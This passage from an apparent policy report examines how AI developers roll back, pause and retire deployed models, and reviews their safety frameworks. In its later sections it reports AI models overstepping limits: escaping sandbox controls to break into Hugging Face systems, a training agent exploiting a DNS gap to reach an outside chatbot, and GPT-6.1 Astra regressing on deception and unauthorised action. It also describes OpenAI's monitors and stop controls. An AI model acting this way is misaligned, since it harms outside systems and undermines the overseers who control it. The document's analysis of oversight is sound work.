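In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent, and Anthropic eventually found three faults in its serving software. McAllister (2025) gives the company's account in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

On 5 August a routing error began sending some Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. After engineers made a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

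The measured share of misrouted requests depends heavily on the denominator. A monitor that averaged over all Sonnet 4 requests would have shown under 1% for more than three weeks, while a few users' entire conversations were going to the wrong server. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If a threshold of 1% of requests had been applied to each platform separately, it would have been crossed on Anthropic's own service at the end of August, but never on Amazon's or Google's.

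Another fault, which began on 25 August, was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. Anthropic identified the problem and rolled the setting back on 2 September. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

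The last fault was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates. A defect in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the defect. In late August 2025 engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same question could then work in one request and fail in the next, and the fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

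Anthropic rolled back the change for its small model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled it back for Sonnet 4, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault there, which is unusual in the public record. The company acted on suspicion because keeping a possibly faulty version would have been worse than losing a small gain in speed. A rollback condition could allow for this by requiring less evidence when reverting would sacrifice little.

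Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how a rollback can be incomplete. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had resolved two issues, which detailed user reports had helped it find. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic had evidently reverted the models it knew were faulty without checking every model that had received the same change.

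McAllister gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely changed. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes, so when negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change. A developer that knows quality has fallen but not which change caused it can only roll back every recent change or keep looking.

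Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), complained that there appeared to be no unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one piece of code gives the right output. The criticism is fair for the compiler defect, because a program can check whether the most probable token stays on the list of candidates without judging the quality of a conversation. Part of what users experience as worse behaviour is ordinary software failure and needs only standard monitoring.

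Among other remedies, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Seven months later, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. Anthropic may still have kept that promise, because the 2026 faults were in Claude Code and did not affect the API, which outside programmers use to connect directly to the model. Tests run through the API would not have detected them. In 2025, when it accepted slower but exact token selection, the company also wrote that "Model quality is non-negotiable". Less than six months later it lowered the reasoning effort, knowing that this would slightly reduce the model's intelligence.

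### Two defaults that OpenAI changed back

OpenAI made a similar trade in the same winter and kept it. In January 2026 it deliberately lowered two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It reduced Standard slightly again on 3 February. The January update also accidentally lowered Extended, the setting for people who want the model to think longer, and OpenAI later raised only that setting again.

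OpenAI did not explain how it discovered the mistake. Detection should have been easy, since the company could have compared the value in use with the one it had intended, without anyone rating answers. It still took 25 days, which suggests that nobody was making the comparison, or that those who did checked only the settings they had meant to change.

The other default was the router that came with GPT-5 in August 2025, which sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. In December 2025 OpenAI removed it for users on the Free and Go plans, who then got the fast model unless they chose otherwise. Wired reported that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that it was expensive and had hurt daily usage because people didn't like to wait.

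A rollback condition can be based on a measurable quantity and still use the wrong one. If Wired's account is right, OpenAI rolled back the router because of measurements of cost and popularity, and many of the affected users may have received worse answers to hard questions afterwards. The router may therefore have been good for users despite its poor usage figures. The GPT-4o update had been bad for users even though its daily usage figures looked good.

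### Reversals after a public outcry

Some faults are so obvious that the developer hardly needs to measure them. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI suspended its text replies the same day. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed an update to code outside the model that had restored outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI removed the instructions but did not change the underlying model, so this was a rollback of the system prompt layer combined with a pause.

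A single confirmed case could reasonably be the threshold for a failure of this kind. But determined users can get nearly any chatbot to write an offensive sentence, so "one confirmed case in reply to an ordinary question" would be closer to what most people have in mind.

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. About three weeks later, it stopped the tool from making pictures of people, after users shared images of racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not made exceptions for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it, but did not say what results the tests had to reach. Some paying users got the feature back about six months later, with a newer image model.

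In July 2026 Google and Meta each withdrew an image feature within days. On 30 July Google announced that Google Earth users could generate imaginary landscapes from real locations, and it removed the function the next day. *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (Combs, 2026) reports that Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, had used it to insert a nonexistent nuclear reactor into a satellite image. In a statement reproduced in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), Google said that people had shared screenshots of images that "appear to violate our policies", and that the feature would remain unavailable while the company worked on stronger guardrails. Google added that the images carried watermarks and had never appeared in the main view, where others could have seen them.

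Here a written standard did exist before the launch, but Google did not identify the policies or say how many violations it had found. Schenck points out that it also did not specify what the new guardrails would block. The company called the move "rolling back", but it was removing a feature, since Google Earth had no earlier version of the image tool to return to.

Meta withdrew its tool for making images from public Instagram accounts after about a week, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026). Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, attributes the withdrawal to privacy concerns and criticism that spread across social media. People objected to what Meta had designed the tool to do, so monitoring its output would not have raised an alarm, and such a mistake has to be caught before launch.

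### The cases compared

The table gives the number of days from deployment to the reversal, pause or fix. "No" in the last four columns means the developer has made nothing of the kind public.

| Case | What changed | How the developer noticed | Days until reverted | Condition published before launch? | Measurable? | Threshold and window? | Named decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
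| Gemini images of people, February 2024 | New feature | Users' screenshots | About 21 (pause) | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Snapshot, possibly system prompt | User complaints and internal signals | About 5 | No | No | No | No |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Snapshot | Automated monitoring | Under 7 | No | Yes, content flags | No | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions | Public posts | Under 1 | No | No | No | No |
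| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Serving software | User reports | 30 (forward fix) | No | No | No | No |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Server setting | User reports | 8 | No | No | No | No |
| Claude token selection, August 2025 | Serving software | User reports | About 10 to 18, depending on the model | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-5 router, December 2025 | Default | Cost and usage figures, according to Wired | About 125 | No | Possibly | No | No |
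| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking, January 2026 | Default | Not disclosed | 25 | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Default | User complaints | 34 | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Code caching bug, March 2026 | Serving software | User complaints | 15 (forward fix) | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Code word limit, April 2026 | System prompt | Broader tests after complaints | 4 | No | Partly, a test score | No | No |
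| Instagram image tool, July 2026 | New feature | Public criticism | About 7 | No | No | No | No |
| Google Earth images, July 2026 | New feature | Users' screenshots | 1 | No | Partly, policy violations | No | No |

None of these developers published a rollback condition before launch, gave a threshold with a time window, or named the person who would decide. The cases differ only in whether the decision was based on something measurable, and only the o4-mini decision clearly was.

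Users or the public flagged the problem in at least ten of the fourteen cases, or eleven counting the word limit, which Anthropic's tests caught only after complaints had prompted a wider search. How long a fault lasted varied mostly with how easily a screenshot could show it. Grok's posts lasted 16 hours, the Google Earth tool a day and the flattering GPT-4o about five days. Gemini's images lasted three weeks, but the outcry built up only in the last few days. Faults that people notice by comparing many conversations, such as shallower reasoning or lost context, lasted 15 to 34 days.

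Two encouraging cases break the pattern. The rise in o4-mini's content flags and the 3% drop from the word limit were both invisible in any single conversation, but somebody was measuring in each case. OpenAI reversed the first in under seven days, and Anthropic reversed the second in four. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they are what one would expect if measurement can prompt a quick rollback without a scandal. The stray Thai characters break the pattern in the other direction. They were easy to recognise in a screenshot but still lasted eight days on Sonnet 4, presumably because they were rare.

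The time a written condition could have saved varies by case. Complaints about the lower effort setting came well before the decision, so a limit agreed on 4 March might have saved weeks. Engineers spent over a week looking for the cause of the caching bug, and a condition would have helped only if it had required them to undo recent changes before investigating. The whole delay with the Extended setting may have happened because nobody checked for a problem.

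The requirements for a return are just as vague in most of these accounts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is somewhat more specific about a model that only the company's own staff were using. OpenAI paused access after failures that its evaluations had missed, and restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. Before restoring access, it replayed earlier incidents, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, missing only ones that it judged low-severity.

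### Reversals that nobody announces

Between August and early December 2026, no large developer appears to have announced the rollback of a deployed model. The nearest events were OpenAI's forward fix for flattery in GPT-6 and the blocked launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. This may mean that launch tests have improved, but it may equally mean that companies reverted changes without announcing them.

Developers have no general duty to report a reversal to the public, and what they publish is uneven. OpenAI's log of model changes has no entry for the end of the router on its cheaper plans. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it updated the same model to be "more measured and grounded in tone". The February update may have been a partial reversal of the January change or an unrelated improvement, and it isn't clear from the two notes which it was.

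The table covers only documented rollbacks, which distorts the comparison in ways that partly cancel out. When a monitoring tool catches a fault while 1% of users have the new version, the developer can revert it without anyone outside noticing and has little reason to write about it. When users catch the fault, the developer has to explain what happened. The table therefore almost certainly exaggerates how often users are the first to notice a fault, and it omits many of the quickest reversals. It also omits regressions that nobody has detected yet, which have the longest delays.

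## Planned retirements and the cost of taking a model away

Retiring a model is hard to hide because its name disappears from the menu, whereas a developer can reverse an update without telling anyone. Retirement is the only kind of withdrawal for which developers regularly publish dates in advance. They usually cite low usage as the reason, and seldom the model's behavior.

### How much notice users get

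OpenAI has no fixed notice period for ChatGPT, as its announcements since August 2025 show.

| Model | Announced | Withdrawn from ChatGPT | Notice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven others | 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025 | None | A simpler choice of models |
| GPT-4o, second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days | Few users, better successors |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days | Limited usage |
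| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days | Limited usage |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (target) | 30 days | None |

OpenAI announced the retirements of GPT-4.5 and o3 in the same note and gave the same reason for both, but did not explain why one group of users got three times as much notice as the other. Users of GPT-5.6 Sol may have had less than the stated 30 days, because Releasebot first recorded that notice on 3 December, 20 days before the target date. However, Releasebot has recorded other entries about a week late. OpenAI's log contained no warning before it announced GPT-5.5's retirement on 14 October, though the company may have warned users elsewhere.

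Programmers who use the API get better terms. OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy gives them at least six months' notice before a generally available model is retired and at least three months for a specialised variant. OpenAI may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises businesses not to rely on previews for critical work unless they can switch quickly. Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised API customers at least 60 days' notice.

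GPT-4o's retirement is the clearest example of the difference in notice between programmers and ChatGPT users. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI told programmers that it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the floating name for the ChatGPT version of the model, on 17 February 2026, which gave them 91 days to prepare. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o on 13 February after 15 days' notice, about what OpenAI offers for a preview model. According to OpenAI, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April, which gave them 64 days.

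The longer notice periods give companies time to test a replacement and adapt their software before the old model is retired. They can also exceed the time a model spends in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol was added there on 9 July 2026 and, if it is removed on schedule, will have been available for 167 days, less than the six months' notice programmers get.

### Why models retire

OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for the final retirement of GPT-4o: newer models now had the personality and creative strengths that users had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In its API notices, the company has cited declining usage, reliability and a wish to make choosing a model easier.

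The notices mention cost less often, although it presumably explains why low usage matters. In its November 2025 commitments on retired models, Anthropic explained that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Sam Altman gave cost as the reason for offering GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on the most expensive individual plan, writing that "it costs a lot of GPUs". But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, denied that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 because of cost.

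Days before that removal, OpenAI conceded in a post about ChatGPT's aims that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI could have cited this fault, which is more serious than low usage, as a reason for the removal. But Turley explained the removal as a simplification, and OpenAI didn't mention the fault in its January 2026 retirement notice either. The fault may have influenced the decision privately, but according to the public record, OpenAI retired the model because few people were choosing it.

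Under one provision of OpenAI's API policy, a model's behaviour could affect how soon it is retired. OpenAI may shorten the notice periods if "safety or compliance concerns" require it, and would then give as much warning as reasonably possible. This resembles a rollback condition but lacks most of the parts, since OpenAI doesn't define a safety concern, say how serious one must be, or name who decides.

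### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed eight older models from each ChatGPT account as GPT-5 arrived. Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that "There's no deprecation period at all". Conversations started with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. In *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Turley told Heath that most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only used the default model, and that many found the menu of models overwhelming.

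Protests followed within hours. Some people complained that GPT-5 gave shorter and less helpful answers, and others compared the change to losing a close friend. Around noon California time on 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August OpenAI had put it back in the menu for all paying users, from the $20-a-month plan upwards, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. This was at most a partial rollback, because free users did not get GPT-4o back and GPT-5 remained the default.

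OpenAI published no criterion for bringing GPT-4o back. It later explained that "a subset of Plus and Pro users" needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It did not say how many users had complained or how many complaints it would have taken to restore the model. Turley said that use of ChatGPT had risen after the launch, so a rule based on total usage would have left GPT-4o switched off.

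The first day's complaints were also a poor measure of GPT-5. The new model's router had broken for part of 7 August, and Altman admitted, in a list of updates copied by Willison (2025), that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some users were probably comparing GPT-4o with a malfunctioning GPT-5. OpenAI could have repaired the fault and counted the complaints again a week later, but people who had lost a tool they depended on would have had to wait. Acting on weak evidence was reasonable because restoring GPT-4o as an option took little effort and deprived nobody of GPT-5.

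Altman said OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to support GPT-4o, but he gave no threshold or period. So when the company reported usage of 0.1% in January, outsiders could not tell whether usage had just crossed a limit or had been below it for months.

The 0.1% also understates demand for the model. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers but reported the figure as a share of all users. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. With the 700 million weekly users of the previous August, 0.1% would be 700,000 people. A daily count also misses anyone who used GPT-4o only at weekends. These problems don't make the retirement wrong, but a usage threshold, like an error threshold, needs a stated denominator.

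OpenAI had also promised notice. Altman said it would be "plenty", and Turley committed to telling people when and how a retirement would happen. The announcement of 29 January kept Turley's promise, but it is debatable whether 15 days was plenty, especially as the company had given programmers their date in November. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own copies through the API before the deadline, using the original model to train them.

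OpenAI handled its next big launch more carefully. The arrival of GPT-6 "does not retire older selectable models", according to *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, so users could compare the old and new models for a while before losing the old ones.

### Studies of people who lost a model

The largest sample comes from a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about two products and compared the 30 days before a major change to each with the 30 days after. One change was the launch of GPT-5. The other came in February 2023, when Replika, an AI companion app, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too.

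The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of these posts about loss for Replika, and about 15% for ChatGPT, also mentioned mental health, with words like "depressed" or "can't cope".

These shifts are large, but they describe posts, and different people may have been posting in the two months. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in a normal month, 200 of them negative. If the next month has the same numbers plus 194 complaints from people who rarely post, the negative share rises from 20% to 33% without any regular member feeling worse. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are a self-selected group and that the wording of posts is not a clinical assessment. Paying ChatGPT users also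 had GPT-4o back for most of the 30 days, so the ChatGPT result reflects the loss of the model, the protest and the model's return, as well as reactions to GPT-5 itself.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One person who used the model as a partner in a creative business called its loss without notice "a huge blow". Another wrote that without GPT-4o their companion was no longer "Rui", the name they had given it.

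Lai also tested whether removing the choice turned private disappointment into protest about rights. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% contained demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. That contrast rests on 31 posts, and posts that mentioned the loss of choice in milder terms were no more likely than the rest to contain demands for rights. The 381 accounts in the sample averaged nearly four posts each, so a few persistent users could account for much of the difference. People who write "forced" may also be more inclined to write about consent anyway. Lai describes the results as associations in the methods section but makes a stronger claim in the conclusion, calling the removal of choice "a key catalyst".

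*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is the study most relevant to reversals. The researchers used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums for accounts of a companion changing or ending, then analysed about 800 posts by hand. People who thought the change was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on, while those who thought they could undo it often kept trying. One user repeatedly fed archived conversations into new chats, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle.

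If that finding holds, bringing a model back for an unspecified period may prolong the distress it is meant to relieve. GPT-4o's users learned from its return that protest could reverse a removal, and for almost six months they had no end date. The evidence is somewhat weak, though. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary table of patterns also lists users who regard the loss as permanent as stuck in attempts to fix it, which contradicts the text. The posts also can't show whether believing in a reversal causes the distress or whether the most distressed people keep hoping.

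### Rolling back a version that people like

All of these studies concern a developer replacing something familiar. A rollback does the same to anyone who has grown used to the newer version, and people who joined after its launch have never used the older one. A business that rewrote its instructions to suit the new model would have to change them again.

Withdrawing a model disrupts users more the longer they have had it. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was available for less than a week, which gave people little time to build a working routine or a friendship around it, but many would have done so after four months. A developer that sets a short observation window therefore protects users from the disruption of a rollback as well as from the fault, if the fault is visible that early.

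The amount of protest is a bad guide to whether a rollback is right, at least when the fault is flattery or excessive warmth, because the people who object most strongly may be those the fault has affected most. According to Boles, GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor, so some of what users mourned was behaviour that OpenAI wanted to reduce. Their distress was still real, and it is a reason to withdraw such a model carefully but not to keep it.

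A developer can hardly give 90 days' notice of a rollback, because users would have to use the faulty version for those 90 days. But it can publish the rollback condition when it launches the version. This would warn users that they might lose the version, and on what grounds, without delaying a rollback.

### When the old version has gone

In August 2025, OpenAI could promise GPT-4o's return within about a day partly because it was still serving the model through the API after removing it from ChatGPT's menu. Limiting the return to paying customers, a minority of users, probably helped too.

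Retirement dates therefore limit how long a rollback remains practical. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the lower effort setting in Claude Code. If a developer launches a new model and gives 30 days' notice for the old one on the same day, the old model will be retired before a fault that takes 34 days to confirm can be rolled back. If the developer gives no notice, as at the launch of GPT-5, a rollback depends from the start on whether it is still running the old model for other users.

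OpenAI plans to keep serving GPT-5.6 Sol after 23 December through a separate offering called Daybreak Blue, and it recommends the model to API customers as a replacement for older ones, so it could probably put the model back in ChatGPT's menu fairly quickly. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its API shutdown by reserving dedicated capacity.

Running a model for a few customers is much easier than running it for everyone. If 0.1% of users choose a model and a rollback moves everybody to it, its traffic could grow up to a thousandfold. The developer would have to take machines away from the newer version, and users would have to wait while it did so.

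In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This rules out deleting a model, the one step that nobody could reverse. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep a retired model running. Restoring one is a slow way to fix a fault that is harming users today, because engineers must first find chips for the model and make it work with the current serving software.

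## What company frameworks and laws say about withdrawing a model

Keeping an old model ready is useful only if someone has the grounds and the authority to bring it back. Most large developers have published rules that bear on this, usually in a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Nearly all of the detail in these frameworks concerns whether to release a model rather than whether to withdraw one that people already use.

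### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

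Before a launch, staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached one of these levels. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper testing by experts. OpenAI also chooses a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and the level it must reach. The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. This procedure has a measurement, a threshold and a decision-maker, but the framework doesn't include the threshold scores.

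OpenAI's rule for the period after launch is much less detailed. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The rule sets no deadline for the review and lists no result that would lead to withdrawal.

Suppose OpenAI requires a model to refuse at least 90% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. The model passes with 91.5%, the rate that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own set. A week after launch, somebody publishes a new trick that lowers the rate to 70%. OpenAI would then have most of a rollback condition, because it would have a threshold and a measurement showing that the model had fallen below it. But the framework would commit OpenAI only to a review, without specifying what happens to the model.

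On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It includes smaller disasters than the older framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

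OpenAI comes close to setting a rollback condition when it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A very good condition could go here, for instance that the risk is no longer acceptable if the company's filters stop fewer than 99% of requests for help with a weapon. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these conditions or to withdraw the model if one is met.

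In its framework, OpenAI says it will reassess the risks of a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting them. It will then update the Model Report, which documents its risk assessment, as appropriate. Every six months it will also decide whether its most capable models need an updated report, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI would presumably do more than revise a report if a model became dangerous, but the framework doesn't commit it to anything more specific.

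The public framework's account of incident response also gives no figure at which OpenAI would revert a model. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators or the press. It then decides how severe the incident is, and a response team investigates the cause and "if necessary" acts to contain the damage. The working procedures are in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which may well contain numbers.

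### A stop rule with a time limit

OpenAI's most exact rule applies inside the company. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused much of its research and expanded its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

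The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams with a highest-priority alert. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

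This rule calls for a pause when there is uncertainty, whereas OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite uncertainty. The monitoring the rule requires is expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored, by OpenAI's estimate.

An incident on 20 September shows how hard it can be to stop an AI agent quickly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's own account, describes how an agent practising search tasks in training found a gap in the settings of the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If this was a highest-priority alert, the staff took far longer than the rule allowed. OpenAI then halted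 training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause, and blocked such connections at two independent layers.

OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would have saved little time on 20 September if most of the delay came from people deciding what to do.

That control appears in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, once a model is public, OpenAI relies on safeguards that block dangerous requests and on later investigations that look for misuse across several accounts. If a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if nobody was harmed, and discloses what happened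 where possible. The report describes in detail how a model moves forward through the three stages but gives no threshold for moving one back.

OpenAI can also stop individual tasks in the public version of GPT-6 Astra. If a monitor detects possible unauthorised behaviour, it pauses the task, and users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review it. On the API, the task ends. OpenAI says it wants future models to behave well enough never to trigger this monitor. It could therefore track how often the monitor stops tasks and set a rate at which it would withdraw the whole model. Some stops would be false alarms, but OpenAI could estimate their share by having people check a sample.

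### How the gates worked for Astra

Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, if a model had Critical cyber ability, OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level. By 18 August it had held back its largest planned training run and paused many other workloads until they met new security requirements. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

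A threshold written 16 months earlier therefore influenced an expensive decision, which is good evidence that such rules can affect what a company does. But some smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, so whether OpenAI "fully halted development" depends on how one reads the phrase. OpenAI wrote the requirements for resuming while the work was paused, then judged for itself that it had met them.

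OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is valuable in a model that works alone for hours, but it may also lead the model to look for a way around a restriction instead of stopping to ask.

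In April 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and it promised afterwards to block launches over behaviour. Seventeen months later it kept that promise when it gave up, or at least postponed, a more capable product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. The decision was easier than a rollback would have been, since no customer had yet built anything on the model.

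The public knows that the model had regressed in two areas, deception and failing to seek authorisation, but OpenAI did not disclose the tests, the scores or the score needed to pass. OpenAI had already introduced a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, so some formal test probably existed in advance. It had also published results that could have served as a baseline. In simulated hacking tests without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

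With a baseline of zero, a single attempt by GPT-6.1 Astra would count as a regression, while a fixed limit of, say, 5% would let the model pass. Outsiders don't know which kind of rule OpenAI used. They also can't apply the standard to models OpenAI has already released, although a model that would fail it today is an obvious candidate for withdrawal.

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework. If it lists the evidence each argument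 depends on, it will also have a list of findings that ought to reopen the decision.

### The other companies

Anthropic once had a rollback clause. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if Anthropic found that a deployed model needed stronger safeguards than it had, and interim measures couldn't reduce the risk, it would replace the model with one below the capability threshold. The withdrawn model could return once the required safeguards were in place. The clause specified the trigger, the action, the version to go back to and the terms of return, but not a deadline or a numerical threshold.

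In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that one company adds little safety by stopping while its competitors continue. That is a serious argument about a race to build dangerous systems, but it applies much less well to ordinary rollbacks. If a model flatters its users or forgets their instructions, returning to an earlier version protects those users whatever other companies do.

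Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls for a safety case before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. It also covers harmful manipulation. The framework describes its capability levels in words and sets no figure for withdrawing a released model. In its framework of February 2025, Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. That covers deployed models in principle, but Microsoft didn't define "sufficiently" in a way an outsider could check.

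xAI was the most willing to use numbers. In its policy of August 2025 it set two limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Both are measurable, but the second is extremely loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. Both were also launch gates. For emergencies, xAI reserved the option of shutting a system down temporarily, without a number attached.

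The table scores the company rules as conditions for withdrawing a deployed model. It includes OpenAI's alert rule for comparison, though that rule stops internal work and doesn't affect customers.

| Rule and date | Measurement | Baseline | Threshold | Window | Decision-maker | Action and deadline | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Yes, how well safeguards work | No | Exists, no figures given | No | Company leadership | Review, no deadline | No |
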